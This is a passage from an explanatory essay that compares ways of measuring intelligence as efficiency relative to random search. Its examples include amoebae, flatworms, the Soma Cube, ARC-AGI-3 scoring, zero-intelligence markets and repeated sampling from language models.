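log₁₀ (average cost of a random walk / average cost for the agent).

Each additional point means the agent needs a tenth as much of the resource being measured, such as time or energy. A score of zero means it does no better than chance.

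| Searcher on the six-dial lock | Average attempts | Search efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Exhaustive search | about 500,000 | 0.3 |
| Listener | 33 | 4.5 |
| Person who knows the code | 1 | 6 |

Both resource totals include everything used until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent can't raise its score by giving up early, as it can when the score is results divided by resources. A random walk takes each random step from its current position, while random search makes a fresh draw each time. The difference hardly matters on the lock, where repeatedly changing one randomly chosen dial to a random new digit takes about 1.02 million moves on average.

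Chis-Ciure and Levin's first biological case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometres away, or about ten cell lengths. They estimate how long a blind search would take by dividing the distance squared by a measure of how fast the cells spread out when they wander at random, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The real amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so its search efficiency is about 2.2 to 2.3. Another common random-walk formula would give 1.9 to 2.0.

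In the second case, flatworms lose their heads when researchers put them in barium chloride, then grow new ones that tolerate it. The new heads are complete by day 37, and about 2,700 genes have different activity levels in them than in the old heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that a worm needs to change a particular combination of ten of these genes, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities. They imagine 100,000 cells that each try one combination every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years, so the worm's search efficiency is about 21.

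Chis-Ciure and Levin note that a random walk is a fair baseline only if the task is described correctly, and warn that handicapping the walk would overstate an agent's intelligence. They consider their assumptions conservative, and for the amoeba they probably are. Their formula gives roughly the time it takes to wander 100 micrometres in any direction, whereas a random walk in open space without walls would take infinitely long on average to hit one particular patch of food.

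The flatworm may be doing something remarkable, but its score of 21 is much less certain, because it depends on facts about the worm's genes that nobody has established. If the worm had to change five genes instead of ten, the score would be 8.6. If a million different combinations of ten worked, it would be about 15. The calculation also assumes that getting only some of the changes right doesn't help. If each correct change helped a little, a blind search that kept its partial successes would need only about 27,000 trials, which 100,000 cells could complete in a single round.

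An agent's score also depends on the size of the task. A listener who scores 4.5 on a six-dial lock scores 18 on a twenty-dial lock by following the same routine, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say that their measure adjusts for a task's difficulty because both costs grow with the size of the search. The measure is therefore better for comparing agents on the same task than for comparing an amoeba on one task with a flatworm on another.

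### Treating the cost of blind search as infinite

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures intelligence by how many times an agent fails before its first success, over many versions of a task. Agents whose failure counts have a lower average and a smaller variance are rated more intelligent. The paper calls this test the Survival Game because, under natural selection, a species also keeps trying until it succeeds or dies out.

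Zhan and colleagues accept that a monkey typing at random would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but argue that its method shows no intelligence because it would need far more resources than any reasonable limit allows. They therefore treat the number of failures as infinite when it approaches the number of attempts needed to try everything. They compare this to treating the sun as infinitely far away, so that its rays are parallel.

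They then define three levels of intelligence:

| Level | Average number of failures | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | infinite | infinite |
| Capable | finite | infinite |
| Autonomous | finite | finite |

In practice, an agent's level depends on how quickly its probability of x failures falls as x grows. The agent is Limited if this probability falls more slowly than 1/x², Capable if it falls at a rate between 1/x² and 1/x³, and Autonomous if it falls faster than 1/x³.

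Without the assumption about infinity, random search would reach the Autonomous level on the six-dial lock. The length of the search has a finite average and variance, and the probability of a search longer than x falls faster than any power of x. Random search is Limited without any special assumption on the lock whose number of dials depends on coin tosses, because its average wait is infinite. The listener is Autonomous on both locks.

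So the assumption makes random search unintelligent in ordinary cases by, in effect, adding a resource limit. Someone who thinks a task has no limit has no reason to accept the assumption. It also makes little sense when there are few options. One of the tests asks AI systems to recognise handwritten digits, so no system can fail more than nine times before it reaches the right answer. Even if a system tried the ten digits in random order, its number of failures would have a finite average and variance.

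The results still show which systems put the right answer near the top of their lists. On the handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier was Limited, a basic neural network was Capable, and a network designed for images came close to Autonomous. On harder tasks in vision, search, recommendation and language, most systems were Limited, although the larger language models approached Capable in coding and competition mathematics.

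For long answers, Zhan and colleagues showed each language model the beginning of an answer written by a person, rather than asking it to solve the whole problem. They then counted how many words the model ranked above the person's next word. They therefore counted failures against a model that would have phrased a correct proof differently.

Zhan and colleagues also forecast that a model would need about 10²⁶ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to be Autonomous at general language tasks, and that hardware would take 70 years to support one. They extrapolated from systems available in early 2025, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters, and their forecasts are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

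### Search methods on a cube puzzle

*Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow, 2025) compares methods on a single puzzle, which makes it easier to see where an advantage comes from. The puzzle is the Soma Cube, whose seven pieces fit together into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube in 240 ways. The simplest method puts pieces in random empty places and takes back the latest piece when it gets stuck. This is already better than pure random search, which would throw away all seven placements after each failure.

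Kardeş and colleagues added rules that imitate how people handle the physical puzzle. One rule fills the cube in a fixed order, and a variant completes the bottom layer first, as people tend to do because of gravity. Another abandons any arrangement that leaves an isolated gap of one or two cells, since every piece fills at least three. The most elaborate method first finds landmarks, which are partial arrangements that lead to many solutions, and other partial arrangements that lead to none. It can then jump straight to a landmark.

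They compared the methods by effective branching factor, which is roughly the number of choices a search explores at each step. Small differences in this factor greatly change the size of the search. Over the puzzle's seven levels, a factor of 5 means 19,531 arrangements, while a factor of 3 means 1,093. The biggest improvements came from abandoning hopeless gaps and using landmarks.

The program has to search for landmarks before it can use them. Kardeş and colleagues found that storing more landmarks made preparation longer but solving faster. Like learning what a lock's clicks mean, this preparation is easier to justify for someone who will solve the puzzle many times.

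### Games scored by the number of actions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a test of AI systems that penalises blind trial and error. The foundation follows Chollet, one of its founders, in treating intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. The test is a set of small games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions, so they must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People who had never seen the games could solve all of them.

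An AI system's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a good human player takes to finish the level and a is the number the system takes. The score is capped slightly above 1. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human player scores 1%. If the six-dial lock were a level and the human player took 33 attempts, a random search that took a million would score about one billionth. In practice, the foundation would stop the search after 165 attempts, because it ends a level after five times the human number of actions.

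The foundation also tried to remove levels that could be solved by random play. It set a limit of one random win in 10,000 tries, but allowed opening levels to be easier. Random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 tries.

The score penalises random search only when a system does it through actions in the game. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a system with an accurate model of the game could try a billion moves internally and lose no points. The foundation's leaderboards show the cost of each run separately.

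When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%, but by November scores were far higher. Under this scoring rule, no system can get a high score mainly by blind trial and error in the games.

Scores depend on the setup as well as the model. On the official leaderboard, every model gets the same short prompt and no added tools. The ARC Prize Foundation also tested models with a "harness", which is software that people write to help a model play. One harness raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation keeps these results off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the system's intelligence, not that of the people who wrote the harness. This distinction doesn't matter to someone interested only in whether the games get solved.

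### Where random choice does well

Random choice can do well when another part of the task filters out bad choices. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. When a budget rule stopped the programs from trading at a loss, the market achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of human traders. The market achieved less without the rule.

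A market with four traders shows how the budget rule helps. Two buyers value an item at $10 and $6, and two sellers have one each, which cost them $4 and $8. If everybody trades, the total gain is $16 − $12 = $4. Random bidding sometimes matches the $10 buyer with the $4 seller, for a gain of $6. The budget rule then stops the other two from trading, since any price would leave one of them with a loss, so the total stays at $6, the best possible result. The market as a whole does well, but an individual who bids at random may still pay $9 for something that a patient buyer could get for $5.

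Random search was also once a strong way to choose hyperparameters, the settings a programmer fixes before training a machine-learning model. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012), James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio compared it with trying every combination on a regular grid. Random search has an advantage when only a few settings matter, which is often the case. If only one of two settings matters, nine trials on a three-by-three grid test three values of that setting, while nine random trials test nine. Random search also needs only 59 trials to have a 95% chance of finding a combination in the best 5%, however many combinations there are.

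This was an advantage over a wasteful fixed order, and methods that learn from earlier trials have since done better than random search. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner et al., 2021) reports on a competition in tuning such settings.

Repeated sampling from a language model is the most important current use of random draws with a checker. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave an open model real software faults to repair. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, where a fault counted as fixed if any attempt passed the tests.

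Despite the title, the model searches far more efficiently than a typing monkey. Suppose only one 100-character program would fix a fault. A monkey with 30 keys would need about 10¹⁴⁸ attempts on average, while a model that gets it right 1% of the time would need 100. By Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure, the model's search efficiency is about 146. The model samples at random, but nearly all its advantage comes from what it learned in training about which programs are likely to work.

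A model that solves a problem only after very many attempts can reach the answer, but it may not do so efficiently. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while another has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, they solve 50% and 1%. The second model overtakes the first at 69 attempts per problem, and with 1,000 it solves almost everything. Which model is better therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make and check.

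*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern in real models. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, did better than the models they started from when given few attempts, but the starting models often caught up and overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models more efficient at reaching answers they could already reach. If intelligence is only the ability to succeed eventually, such training adds nothing to it and may reduce it, though a user who gets only one attempt would still choose the trained model.

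Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why gains across a whole test slow down as samples are added. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts, as it does on the six-dial lock. But a test can include a few problems that each attempt has only a tiny chance of solving, and these make up more and more of what remains unsolved, like the rare many-dial locks built by coin tosses.
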